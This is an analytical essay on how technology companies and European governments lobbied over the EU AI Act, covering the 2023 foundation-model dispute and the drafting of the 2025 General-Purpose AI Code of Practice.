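**Education and employment.** The Council exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Daniel Leufer of Access Now told Perrigo that an exemption added after the White Paper "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". But others wanted the same thing. The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) praised the Council's classification of high-risk systems, although it remained "gravely troubled" by the Act as a whole. The exemption's timing therefore doesn't show that OpenAI was responsible for it.

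The adopted Act exempts systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk. But it covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and it never exempts a listed system that profiles people. It therefore covers most of the applicant-ranking tools that OpenAI's suggested wording would have left out.

Adding up the table would be misleading because some requests mattered more than others. Avoiding high-risk status for all its models mattered far more to OpenAI than the rule on safety updates, which it admitted might not apply to it. OpenAI's preferences may also have shifted as the options changed, and a company that comes to support whatever compromise is available will appear to have succeeded. A spokesperson told Perrigo that OpenAI supported the late introduction of foundation models as a separate category, which it had not asked for in the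 White Paper.

Microsoft's requests of September 2023 had more varied results. The adopted Act does not require providers to use independent experts, which is what Microsoft wanted. Microsoft also got most of what it wanted on companies that consider their own system exempt from the high-risk rules. These companies must record their reasoning and register the system, but they don't have to notify a regulator and give it three months to object.

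Microsoft wanted to delete the required summary of copyrighted training material, but the Act requires a summary of all the content used for training. Two other results were mixed. Providers must document their models' energy use but don't have to publish it. People who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its AI origin, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

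### Studies of the 2020 consultation

The Commission consulted the public between February and June 2020, before it wrote its proposal, and received 1,216 responses. EU-based organisations sent 505 of the usable responses, and businesses sent about 40% of these. Respondents rated six concerns about AI and six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Not all respondents answered every question.

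| Type of organisation | Average concern about AI | Average importance of mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Academic institutions | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| NGOs | 4.6 | 4.7 |

Businesses wanted less regulation than the other groups, but they still considered mandatory requirements important. Technology businesses scored 4.1 on requirements and other businesses 4.2, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Businesses and other groups disagreed more in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

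These answers suggest that most businesses wanted some regulation and should not be placed at 0 on a scale where 0 means no law at all. But telling the Commission that clear safety rules are important is much easier than accepting a particular duty that costs money to meet. The questions were also too general to show who wanted the duties to fall on the builder of a general-purpose model.

Three master's theses try to connect what groups said with what happened to the Act. They deserve less weight than published research, and each has a problem that would weaken any study.

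In *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics*, a one-year master's thesis at Lund University, Loehr (2022) used a computer to analyse the texts that groups sent to the consultation, and presents this method as a way to avoid the bias of interviews. Loehr found that the smaller coalition of civil society groups had more success than expected.

A person still chooses which texts to compare and what counts as a match, even though a computer applies the same rule to every document. Loehr also finished in mid-2022, before either Parliament or the Council had adopted a position, so the result can describe success only in the early stages of the Act, not in the later fight over general-purpose AI.

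In *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) followed the consultation through to the adopted Act. Lake started with 440 position papers and kept 326 after removing those that were too short or not in English. Lake used a set of rules to search each sentence for words linked to themes such as rights, innovation or certification, then sorted the papers into six clusters with similar themes. Lake then measured how closely each cluster matched two official texts, the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI and the adopted Act.

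The clusters only partly separated companies from campaigners. Businesses and their associations made up about 70% of the industry-oriented cluster, but the largest cluster, on technical governance, mixed companies, universities, NGOs and public authorities. Between the White Paper and the Act, similarity to the official text fell least for the technical cluster and most for the industry-oriented and innovation-oriented clusters, with the rights-oriented cluster in between.

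Lake argues that legal drafting filters out demands that cannot be written as rules, because a law has to specify who must do what and who will check. "Human oversight for hiring software" can become an article, but "Europe should lead the world in trustworthy AI" cannot, no matter how many people ask for it. This would explain why rich companies did no better than others on this measure, and why the law included the bans and oversight rules that rights groups wanted but not their broader ethical language.

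The idea is plausible, but Lake's measurements offer only limited support for it. Lake's example search terms include "regulation", and the AI Act calls itself "this Regulation" throughout. Unless Lake removed those phrases, part of the apparent shift towards governance reflects the standard style of EU laws. Keyword searches also produce odd matches. In one of Lake's examples, the rules counted a sentence about the legitimacy of an arrest as a statement about trust in AI. Lake writes in one place that the rules captured about 9% of sentences, but figures in the thesis's appendix imply roughly half.

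A bigger problem is that statements can share a theme and still disagree. The method counts both "We need strict certification" and "certification would ruin us" as statements about certification. It also misses successful deletions, because if companies persuade lawmakers to remove a duty, the law contains no sentence for the computer to match. Many of the requests in the released papers were for deletions. Lake's result is therefore compatible with a good deal of successful lobbying. Lake makes no claim about which groups had influence, but goes too far in treating the pattern as evidence against "lobbying capture".

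### What seven Council representatives said

*Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act* (Padeiro, 2024), a master's thesis at ISCTE in Lisbon, used interviews instead of a scale. Between May and July 2024, Padeiro interviewed seven people who had represented their governments in the Council's work on the Act, each from a different member state. The thesis covers lobbying by Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not by OpenAI.

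The seven representatives Padeiro interviewed disagreed about whether the companies' lobbying helped their case. All said that position papers were an important part of it. Some valued the papers for technical explanations that their own governments could not provide. Others complained that the papers were lobbying "disguised as information" or that there were too many to digest. Two called Google's lobbyists naggers, and one of the two reported calls to private phone numbers.

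The most relevant testimony concerns general-purpose AI. One representative said that the companies had lobbied hard to delay or soften the rules, and that the Council's decision to leave the details for later was a compromise caused by this pressure. Others agreed that the companies had affected the discussion but said they did not get everything they wanted. This testimony comes from people who were in the negotiations, and it is evidence about causes, which comparing texts cannot provide. It seems to conflict with Bitkom's objection to the same decision. Both may be right if the companies most wanted no duties but preferred a delay to immediate duties, because their lobbying could then have led to a delay that still disappointed them.

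Padeiro concludes that the five companies had a "severe impact" on the Act and that the final text "reflected precisely their preferences". The interviews do not support so strong a claim. Padeiro states at the outset the assumption that lobbying had influence, so the study could not have found that it had none. The seven interviewees represented a quarter of the member states, and Padeiro chose them partly because they had dealt with these lobbyists.

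Padeiro also credits the companies with the Act's risk-based approach, but SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) points out that the approach was already in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Lobbying during the Council's negotiations could at most have helped preserve it. The companies may have helped bring it about before 2021, but interviews with Council representatives about later negotiations can't establish that.

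### Does business usually lose?

The study of 70 proposals by Dür and colleagues gives some idea of what to expect from an EU law. In 95 interviews, Commission officials identified the disputed issues in each proposal and placed the groups and the outcome on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers checked 251 of these placements against what groups had written in consultations and found close agreement.

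Success scores could range from −100 to +100. Business groups averaged −1.8, and citizen groups, such as environmental and consumer organisations, averaged 25.2. About 65% of citizen groups ended up more than five points better off than they would have been without a new law, compared with 39% of business groups. Another 12% of citizen groups ended up more than five points worse off, compared with 44% of business groups.

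Which side did better depends on how success is measured. With no new law, the median policy would have been at 0. The median business group wanted 27, the median citizen group wanted 100, and the median outcome was 50. Business groups were 23 points from the outcome and citizen groups were 50 points away, so business would have won on distance alone. Citizen groups won on the study's measure because existing policy was so far from what most of them wanted. More than a third of the business groups wanted no change and could not have scored above zero on that measure.

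The averages also varied with the circumstances.

| Circumstances | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| Much conflict between groups | −8.7 | 28.1 |
| Little conflict between groups | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| Parliament decides jointly with the Council | −2.6 | 30.8 |
| Parliament is only consulted | 23.6 | 14.1 |

The AI Act belongs in the rows where business did badly, so companies would be expected to do badly here too. The outcome for the Act as a whole fits that prediction reasonably well. Companies previously faced no EU law specifically on AI, and the Act gave them a long one with large fines. Many of them considered the law too strict.

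The findings of Dür and colleagues fit general-purpose AI less well. They explain their result partly by an alliance between the Commission, which wants to pass new laws, citizen groups, which want stricter standards, and Parliament, which tends to support both. In their data, the median Commission position was 70, well above that of business. On general models, the Commission's proposal was close to 0, which initially made it an ally of Google and Microsoft. This should have helped the companies, since a group's success in the study fell by 0.84 points for every point of distance from the Commission's position.

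Business was also divided, because small firms that used general-purpose models wanted the companies that built them to carry more of the duties. Dür and colleagues found that business did worse than citizen groups whether or not it was united, so these splits do not explain the general pattern. But they make it hard to score the AI Act as a win or loss for business as a whole, because one company can win and another lose on the same clause.

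## The dispute over foundation models, October to December 2023

Explaining why the rules on general-purpose AI changed in the last months of 2023 requires more than comparing requests with the final text. Process tracing can explain the change, at least in principle, if the rival explanations make different predictions about who did what and when.

Some evidence can rule out an explanation. If a minister changed position before first meeting a company, the meeting did not cause the change. Other evidence can nearly prove an explanation, such as a ministry memo that recommends a new position because of a company's paper. Most evidence, such as a dinner or a shared slogan, does neither, and it supports an explanation only if it would be surprising under the rival explanations.

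The open questions are why France, Germany and Italy turned against binding rules for foundation models weeks before the deadline, and what difference their opposition made.

### How the talks broke down

In October 2023 the Spanish presidency, which negotiated for the Council, proposed sorting foundation models into tiers, with stricter duties for the most capable. Parliament accepted the idea and gave up its plan to apply the same rules to every foundation model, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk?*

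A Spanish draft of 5 November would have required every provider to document its model's performance and limits and show that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them in an EU database, assess systemic risks and undergo audits. Negotiators still disagreed about how to identify those models.

France, Germany and Italy objected to any binding rules for foundation models at a Council working-party meeting on 9 November. The next day, Parliament's team walked out of a technical meeting because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the MEP Axel Voss, said that at that moment he would have given the law "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

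The three governments had a lot of leverage. A qualified majority in the Council requires governments representing 65% of the EU's population, and these three represented almost half. They needed only one more government to block a deal formally. Table.Media expected that binding rules on foundation models would not get a majority without their support.

About a week later, Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). The paper rejected both "un-tested norms" and the two tiers, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card describing what the model can do, its limits and the results of tests for bias and security. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no penalties at first. The EU could introduce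 them later only if developers repeatedly broke the code without correcting the problem, and only after an impact assessment.

In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Jascha Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory with nothing to enforce it. Voss rejected the paper too, although earlier that year he had opposed treating chatbots as high-risk. He said that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". Meyer quotes him in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (2023) and describes the governments' move as a U-turn.

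The Commission then offered a compromise that avoided the term "foundation model" but still required documentation and official monitoring for particularly powerful general-purpose models. Another technical meeting on 27 November made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models*. The trilogue that began on 6 December broke up after 22 hours without a deal, Euronews reported. Negotiators resumed on 8 December and reached agreement the next day, with basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful.

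### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a co-founder and adviser who had been France's digital minister until 2022. As minister, he told a technology conference in New York, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." By October 2023 he was warning that the AI Act could kill Mistral. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying former government colleagues or owning shares in technology companies, and that his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. Max Tegmark, whose institute published the pause letter, argued with O online and said former officeholders should stay out of politics related to their old portfolios.

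O's new job is an obvious explanation for his change of view, but there are other possible ones. ChatGPT was released between his two statements, and he could favour AI regulation in general while opposing particular duties.

At the end of June 2023, O helped start an open letter with René Obermann, the chair of Airbus, and the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg. Executives from about 150 European companies signed it, though Verdict reported over 160 signatories. They warned that Parliament's text would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". They objected that it would regulate foundation models strictly regardless of their use, and impose disproportionate costs and liability on the companies that developed or deployed them.

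Many of the signatories ran companies that would buy AI models rather than build them, so they stood to lose if the law put fewer duties on the builders. Their support is some evidence that the worry about competitiveness extended beyond the start-ups, but they may not have studied how the law would divide the duties.

Mistral also had access to the French state. President Macron invited the company to dinner at the Élysée Palace. O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, sat on a government advisory committee on generative AI. The state investment bank Bpifrance had invested in the company, according to The Irish Times' *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023).

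In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with the government, including some with the economy minister, Robert Habeck, and the digital minister, Volker Wissing. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also met the whole cabinet at a retreat in August. In lobbying papers obtained by LobbyControl, the company asked Germany to regulate applications of AI but not the models themselves. Wissing later told Reuters that this approach was necessary "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide", The Decoder reports.

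Mistral denied trying to block regulation. In November 2023 Mensch said it only wanted rules that did not unfairly favour established companies, none of which was European. But in a post that Willison (2023) reproduced, Mensch compared foundation models to the programming language C, which people can use to write malware. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote, and he saw nothing in the models' behaviour that justified new rules for them.

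The denial is therefore fair about Mistral's view of the whole Act, since Mensch accepted rules for products. It is misleading about the part in dispute, because he opposed binding duties on the models themselves. His comparison also misses an important difference, which is that a programming language has no training data that could give it a bias against women who have taken career breaks.

### Three explanations and their predictions

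| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Large US companies prevailed through European allies | The companies worked with the start-ups before the governments changed position. The governments asked for what the companies wanted, and the deal was lenient on the largest model builders. |
| European start-ups moved their own governments | Each government heard from its start-up first, then took up requests it had not supported before. |
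| The governments followed an industrial policy they already held | The policy was older than the start-ups' lobbying, and a government without a leading start-up took the same line. |

More than one of these can be partly true. For example, a government may already want a national champion but not know which clause of a law threatens that company until the company explains.

### Did US companies work through the start-ups?

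In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral and said it would offer the start-up's models on its cloud service. The technology journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies had been preparing the deal during the negotiations. In a comment archived on a Nexa mailing list, he wrote that many people involved in the Act had noticed large technology companies going quiet towards the end because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft.

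France's finance ministry denied knowing about the deal in advance or lobbying on Microsoft's behalf, according to The Star's *France had no prior knowledge of Microsoft's Mistral AI deal, official says* (2024). The ministry had an obvious interest in denying this, but nobody has produced evidence that contradicts it.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later said the talks with Mistral had taken "some months of work". Bertuzzi (2024) concludes in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that Mistral was negotiating with Microsoft while lobbying for looser rules. This is probably true of at least the final weeks of lobbying, because the companies announced their partnership only eleven weeks after the December deal on the AI Act. Mistral had asked officials for help against large American companies, and those officials would have wanted to know about the talks.

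But the talks do not explain Mistral's position well. O had helped launch the open letter in June. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reports that by early October Mensch was saying publicly that the firms building applications should be responsible for their safety. Mistral had its own commercial reasons to think so. Microsoft's €15 million was also small compared with the more than €100 million Mistral had raised within two months of its founding.

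Google and Microsoft also sent governments detailed papers in the autumn. On 23 November DigitalEurope (2023), a trade association whose members include both companies, published a joint industry letter saying that the concept of "high-impact" models "cannot be measured". Direct lobbying may still have faded in the last two weeks, perhaps because Mistral had taken it over or because the large companies had accepted the tiers.

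The three governments repeated Microsoft and OpenAI's argument for regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself. But Microsoft's October paper accepted rules for the most capable models, while the governments' plan would have exempted even those. A government that was simply following Microsoft would have had no reason to oppose those rules, unless Microsoft was privately asking for more than it put in writing. The final deal also placed the heaviest duties on the companies with the most powerful models. The American companies had useful allies in Europe, but there is little evidence that the companies directed them.

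### Did the start-ups move their governments?

The timing fits this explanation. France drafted rules for general-purpose AI in the spring of 2022, while O was still digital minister, and all three governments were in the Council when it adopted such rules that December. Mistral and Aleph Alpha began meeting ministers in mid-2023. By November, their governments opposed binding rules for foundation models.

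*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, is the most detailed attempt to trace this process. Wang used official documents, company papers, meeting records and press reports to reconstruct events from June 2022 to December 2023. The thesis combines process tracing with congruence analysis, which compares the predictions of different theories with what happened.

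Wang notes that American companies lobbied heavily before June 2023, but Parliament still adopted strict duties. The European start-ups joined in after that, and the rules became weaker. Wang tests three possible reasons for the start-ups' apparent success.

- **They had exclusive access to their governments.** Wang finds support for this in the Élysée dinner and the German meetings, and finds few records of large American companies lobbying national governments directly.
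- **They used different tactics or arguments.** Wang rejects this, because both groups combined private meetings with public warnings and argued that strict rules would harm European competitiveness.
- **Officials trusted them more.** Wang thinks this likely because the start-ups represented European independence from American technology, but admits that the evidence is indirect.

All three of Wang's hypotheses are about how the start-ups caused the change, not whether they did, so testing them could not show that the governments would have acted the same way without the lobbying. The two periods are also hard to compare because the main dispute moved. Before June it was in Parliament, which tends to favour stricter rules, and afterwards national governments could block the text.

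The claim that the start-ups had exclusive access is also weak. Few such meetings were on public record, and Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft met European leaders. Google and Meta also sat on the same French advisory committee as Mistral. The start-ups may well have had better access than these larger companies. Wang acknowledges that missing documents leave gaps in the causal chain.

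Other evidence comes closer to showing influence. According to LobbyControl's research, which Wang cites, German ministers went through each of Aleph Alpha's arguments against strict model rules. This shows that the ministers heard the arguments and took them seriously, but not that they had held a different view beforehand.

In France, Stanislas Polu, who founded another AI start-up, wrote in June 2023, after the Élysée dinner, that he had been able to "say something one week" and see the state make an announcement based on it the next. Polu may have exaggerated his influence. He was also writing five months before France took its stand in the Council, so his account is better evidence of Macron's openness to start-ups than of how France decided its position on foundation models.

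Some of the governments' behaviour suggests that they were not simply passing on their start-ups' requests. In a podcast in November, Mensch said that regulators should focus only on the most powerful models. The three governments opposed a separate tier for those models, even though such a tier would have left Mistral's smaller models with lighter duties. Italy signed the joint paper although it had no company as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha.

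German industry and the government also disagreed after the deal. In January 2024, KI Bundesverband (2024), the German AI industry association, expressed surprise that the government was still hesitating to approve the Act. The association had its own criticisms of the Act, but warned that if the law failed, months of uncertainty might do more damage.

### Had the governments already chosen this policy?

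France and Germany had wanted European rivals to American technology companies long before 2023. In 2005 they launched Quaero, a publicly funded search engine meant to compete with American ones. The project ended unsuccessfully in 2013. In April 2023, before Aleph Alpha's series of meetings began, an internal memo at Germany's economy ministry recommended making the ministry more visible on AI because the subject was getting a lot of media coverage. The ministry therefore had a political reason to be seen with a successful German AI company.

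In *Negotiating the EU AI Act*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Haziyev (2025) tries to explain each country's position by its institutions. Haziyev compares EU legislative texts, national AI strategies and public statements, using theories about how a country's past choices and type of capitalism shape its policies. The thesis links France's policy of building European champions to its tradition of a strong central state and its pursuit of "strategic autonomy". It describes Germany's approach as more cautious, with an emphasis on legal clarity, accountability and managing risk.

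This helps to explain why a start-up like Mistral found a receptive audience in Paris. It explains Germany's position less well, since one might expect a cautious government concerned with accountability to support some binding rules for the most powerful models. Long-standing traditions alone also cannot explain why both governments changed position within about a year. Official strategies and speeches show how governments justified their choices, which may differ from what persuaded ministers in private.

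The governments' stated reasoning is the best evidence for this explanation. According to Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023), they worried that if only the large, mostly American providers had to follow a code, customers would trust smaller European ones less. That would explain why they opposed the tiers even though tiers seemed to favour European companies. It would also explain Italy's support, because a government can have this worry without having a company like Mistral in its country.

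By late 2023, ChatGPT had made general-purpose AI models look economically vital, and France and Germany each had a company that seemed able to compete. These changes explain the timing better than national traditions do. They also explain it better than established industrial policy, because France already wanted technological independence in 2022, when it drafted duties for general-purpose AI.

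The most plausible account combines the second and third explanations. The governments already wanted European champions, and the start-ups gave them a concrete reason to think that rules for foundation models would hinder that goal. The start-ups probably had some influence, but more on when and how firmly the governments opposed the rules than on the goal itself. The evidence is better for Germany, where researchers obtained Aleph Alpha's papers, than for France, and there is almost none for Italy. Ministry drafts from before and after the meetings would help settle the question.

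### A defeat for campaigners and a manageable law for Mistral

The three governments did not get most of what they asked for.

| What they asked for | What the December deal contained |
|---|---|
| Codes of conduct instead of legal duties | Legal duties, with codes as a way to show compliance |
| No separate tier for the most powerful models | Two tiers |
| No penalties at first | Fines, but only from a year after the duties apply |
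| Model cards | Compulsory technical documentation, with an exemption for many open-source models |

Codes still had an important place in the law. At a briefing by Science Media Center (2024), an expert welcomed letting companies write codes that the Commission could then declare generally valid, because this would bring in industry knowledge and make vague provisions more specific.

The Spanish draft of 5 November is a better baseline for judging what the revolt achieved than Parliament's June position, which Wang and Corporate Europe Observatory mainly use. The June baseline makes the retreat look larger, because Parliament had already accepted tiers before the three governments blocked the talks. The November draft and the December deal both included documentation and copyright duties for models in general, and risk assessments for the most powerful. The main loss after 5 November was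 the compulsory auditing of those models.

The rules became stricter in one respect during the last weeks. According to Wang, the Commission's November compromise set the threshold for the top tier at 10²⁶ computing operations, and negotiators lowered it to 10²⁵ in December. The lower threshold covers more models, though Wang treats the change as part of a deepening retreat.

This comparison may understate the start-ups' influence. France and four other governments had circulated an informal paper by mid-October, and the Spanish presidency may have softened its draft in advance to keep those governments' support.

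Campaigners still had reasons to call the result a defeat. Parliament had wanted every builder of a foundation model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and the deal required this only for the top tier. Corporate Europe Observatory said that GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold at the time. A legal commentary by Verfassungsblog (2023) said that Gemini and one or two others might also qualify, but called the minimum standards for the rest "a tiger too toothless". It added that developers were making smaller models more powerful, citing Mistral's latest, so a capable model could stay below the threshold.

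Corporate Europe Observatory and two partner groups exaggerated in March 2024 when they said that general-purpose AI had been "largely exempted" from the rules. Providers below the threshold still had binding duties, and a fixed threshold covers more models as companies use more computing power to train them. After the Microsoft deal, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told reporters that it had been "good not to water down our ambition" on the riskiest models despite strong lobbying from companies like Mistral, RTÉ reports. He was defending his own work, but the top tier did survive, which supports his claim.

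Mistral had much less to worry about because its models were below the threshold and those it released as open source were exempt from the documentation duties. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". Andrulis said that "a lot of work" had brought "significant improvements on the finish line", but did not say who had done the work.

O's warning in October 2023 that the law could kill Mistral was probably in part a bargaining position. In July, a month after Parliament adopted its strict text, the company had said it intended to comply fully with the coming law, and within months of the deal Mensch was calling the law manageable. The open-source exemption was a real gain for Mistral, but the Spanish draft had already reserved the heaviest duties for models much more powerful than Mistral's. In March 2025 Mensch still thought the Act had been premature and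 too focused on technology, but Bertuzzi (2025) reports that he considered the rules "in a workable state" and no longer saw regulation as Europe's biggest problem.

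## Lobbying after adoption: the Code of Practice and the delays

The AI Act required companies that build general-purpose models to assess risks and respect copyright, but it left most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, much as Google had suggested in October 2023. Companies and campaigners therefore kept arguing about those duties after the EU adopted the law. In mid-2025, many businesses asked the EU to postpone parts of the Act that had not yet taken effect.

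This later lobbying is better documented than the 2023 negotiations. The Code's drafters published each draft and explained some of their changes, so readers can sometimes compare a company's request with the drafters' reasons. Germany's lobby register now publishes papers that companies send to ministries. Microsoft's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026), an entry in that register, lists nine papers on the AI Act from December 2024 to March 2026. Google's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) lists six on the Code, one of them 102 pages long.

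### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees the rules for general-purpose AI, organised the drafting of the code, and 13 independent experts led it. They included Yoshua Bengio, whom the Future of Life Institute had consulted on the pause letter; the former MEP Marietje Schaake; and Rishi Bommasani, one of the Stanford researchers who introduced the term "foundation model". The experts chaired or vice-chaired four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, identifying risks, technical safeguards, and how companies govern risk internally.

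Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening online meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 and took comments on each. The European Commission counted 354 written submissions on the first draft, and the AI Office counted more than 1,600 responses by the end. The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

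In autumn 2024, the European Commission announced that it would invite model builders to "special workshops" with the chairs at each stage of the drafting, in addition to the general meetings. Civil society had no equivalent until the last round, when the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) said that the chairs planned additional workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on other companies' models.

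### Did model builders have better access?

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation of how the Code of Practice was drafted. They interviewed participants, several anonymously, and read lobbying papers, including confidential ones by Google and Microsoft. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the firms reportedly invited to the providers' workshops.

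About 350 other organisations had to rely on the general meetings, where participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for the ones they wanted answered. They could not unmute themselves or post comments, only react with emojis. Several said they never received the minutes of the providers' workshops, despite a promise to share them. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom-of-expression group, said that when civil society finally got a workshop, organisers told participants that only minor changes were still possible.

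Small organisations also struggled with short deadlines, because many had only one or two people following the whole process. By contrast, the five largest US technology companies spent more than €35 million on EU lobbying in 2025, according to SOMO.

Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". His claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement of special workshops for providers. A better defence is that the providers would have to carry out the measures and knew most about whether they were practical. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil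 society.

The two campaign groups also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. Wavestone, the lead firm, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Accenture, which worked with several model builders, had bought the second firm, Intellera. The third was CEPS, a think tank whose corporate members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups complained to the European Ombudsman in June 2025.

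Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. The summaries could have mattered, because the chairs had hundreds of submissions and little time. But the groups gave no example of a slanted summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, and the other two did not reply.

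Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious charge in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They wrote that as the drafting ended, the Commission held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and gave them exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz was a senior Commission official until that year, so he may have had good sources, but the article doesn't name any company that saw the text or cite any document. Sifted reported that EU officials presented a final draft to model providers on 2 July, eight days before publication. This offers the charge only limited support, because the meeting came after the article and the report doesn't show that only American companies saw the draft or that anyone changed it at their request.

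### Outside testing

Providers clearly had extra access, and the successive drafts help show what they gained. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) would have required companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing any model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most powerful models. The drafting experts also asked readers when such testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive, so they were already considering exceptions.

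The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024, narrowed the duty to use outside assessors. A company would need them for a given risk only if it could not show that its model added no danger beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. If it searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor, it could do the work internally.

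The experts said their new conditions responded to participants' concerns. Providers had told them that outside assessment was still immature and that a strict rule could turn into "a de facto pre-approval regime", while other participants wanted compulsory testing before release. The experts added that companies could disagree with an assessor's recommendations and need not follow them.

This is unusually good evidence of influence, because the people who changed the text cited the companies' objections as a reason. It is less clear how much difference the objections made, since the experts had invited suggestions for exceptions and thought that the Act's preamble supported a conditional duty. The change came before President Trump returned to office in January 2025, so his administration's pressure on the EU cannot explain it.

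The companies then tried to remove the remaining requirement. In February 2025 Google sent Germany's finance ministry its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which argued that mandatory outside assessments could expose sensitive intellectual property and create bottlenecks. The Code's third draft still called for independent experts, as the trade association techUK (2025) noted. In April, Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* asked for a Code that "encourages, rather than requires" their use. Microsoft pointed out that the Act allows internal or external testing and that few people were qualified to assess such models from outside.

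They did not get this. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the final Code requires independent external evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or the company searches for a qualified evaluator but cannot find one.

The duty that Microsoft and Google accepted was narrower than the one in the first draft but stricter than the one in the AI Act itself. Parliament's 2023 text had mentioned independent experts, but Microsoft asked for the reference to be deleted, and the adopted law left it out. The Code brought independent experts back for the most powerful models of any company that signed. Google therefore had some grounds to complain that the drafters were reviving ideas that legislators had "debated and rejected".

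The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, also asked for changes. Its *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle* (2025), another entry in the German register, records a request for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. This lobbying may have helped the requirement survive, although the experts might also have kept it because they believed in it.

### Discrimination, manipulation and copyright

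The Code also lists the risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk must assess. The first draft listed six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, AI that speeds up AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The second draft merged the AI research risk into loss of control and kept the other five.

| Provision | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
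|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Required | Required under certain conditions | Still required | Required, with two exemptions |
| Manipulation | Must assess | Must assess | Must assess | Must assess |
| Discrimination | Must assess | Must assess | Consider | Consider |

Google and Microsoft both asked to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the optional risks, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that they used identical wording. The third draft made this change, requiring companies to examine discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to a model's most advanced capabilities. Van der Geest objected that the companies themselves would decide what was foreseeable. Eight current and former MEPs expressed "great concern" to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible.

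Corporate Europe Observatory concludes from the matching wording that Google and Microsoft coordinated their positions. The two companies almost certainly used a common text, but it may have come from a trade association, as with the data-centre rules, where DigitalEurope and Microsoft proposed the same amendments. The matching wording also does not show that the drafters acted on the companies' requests.

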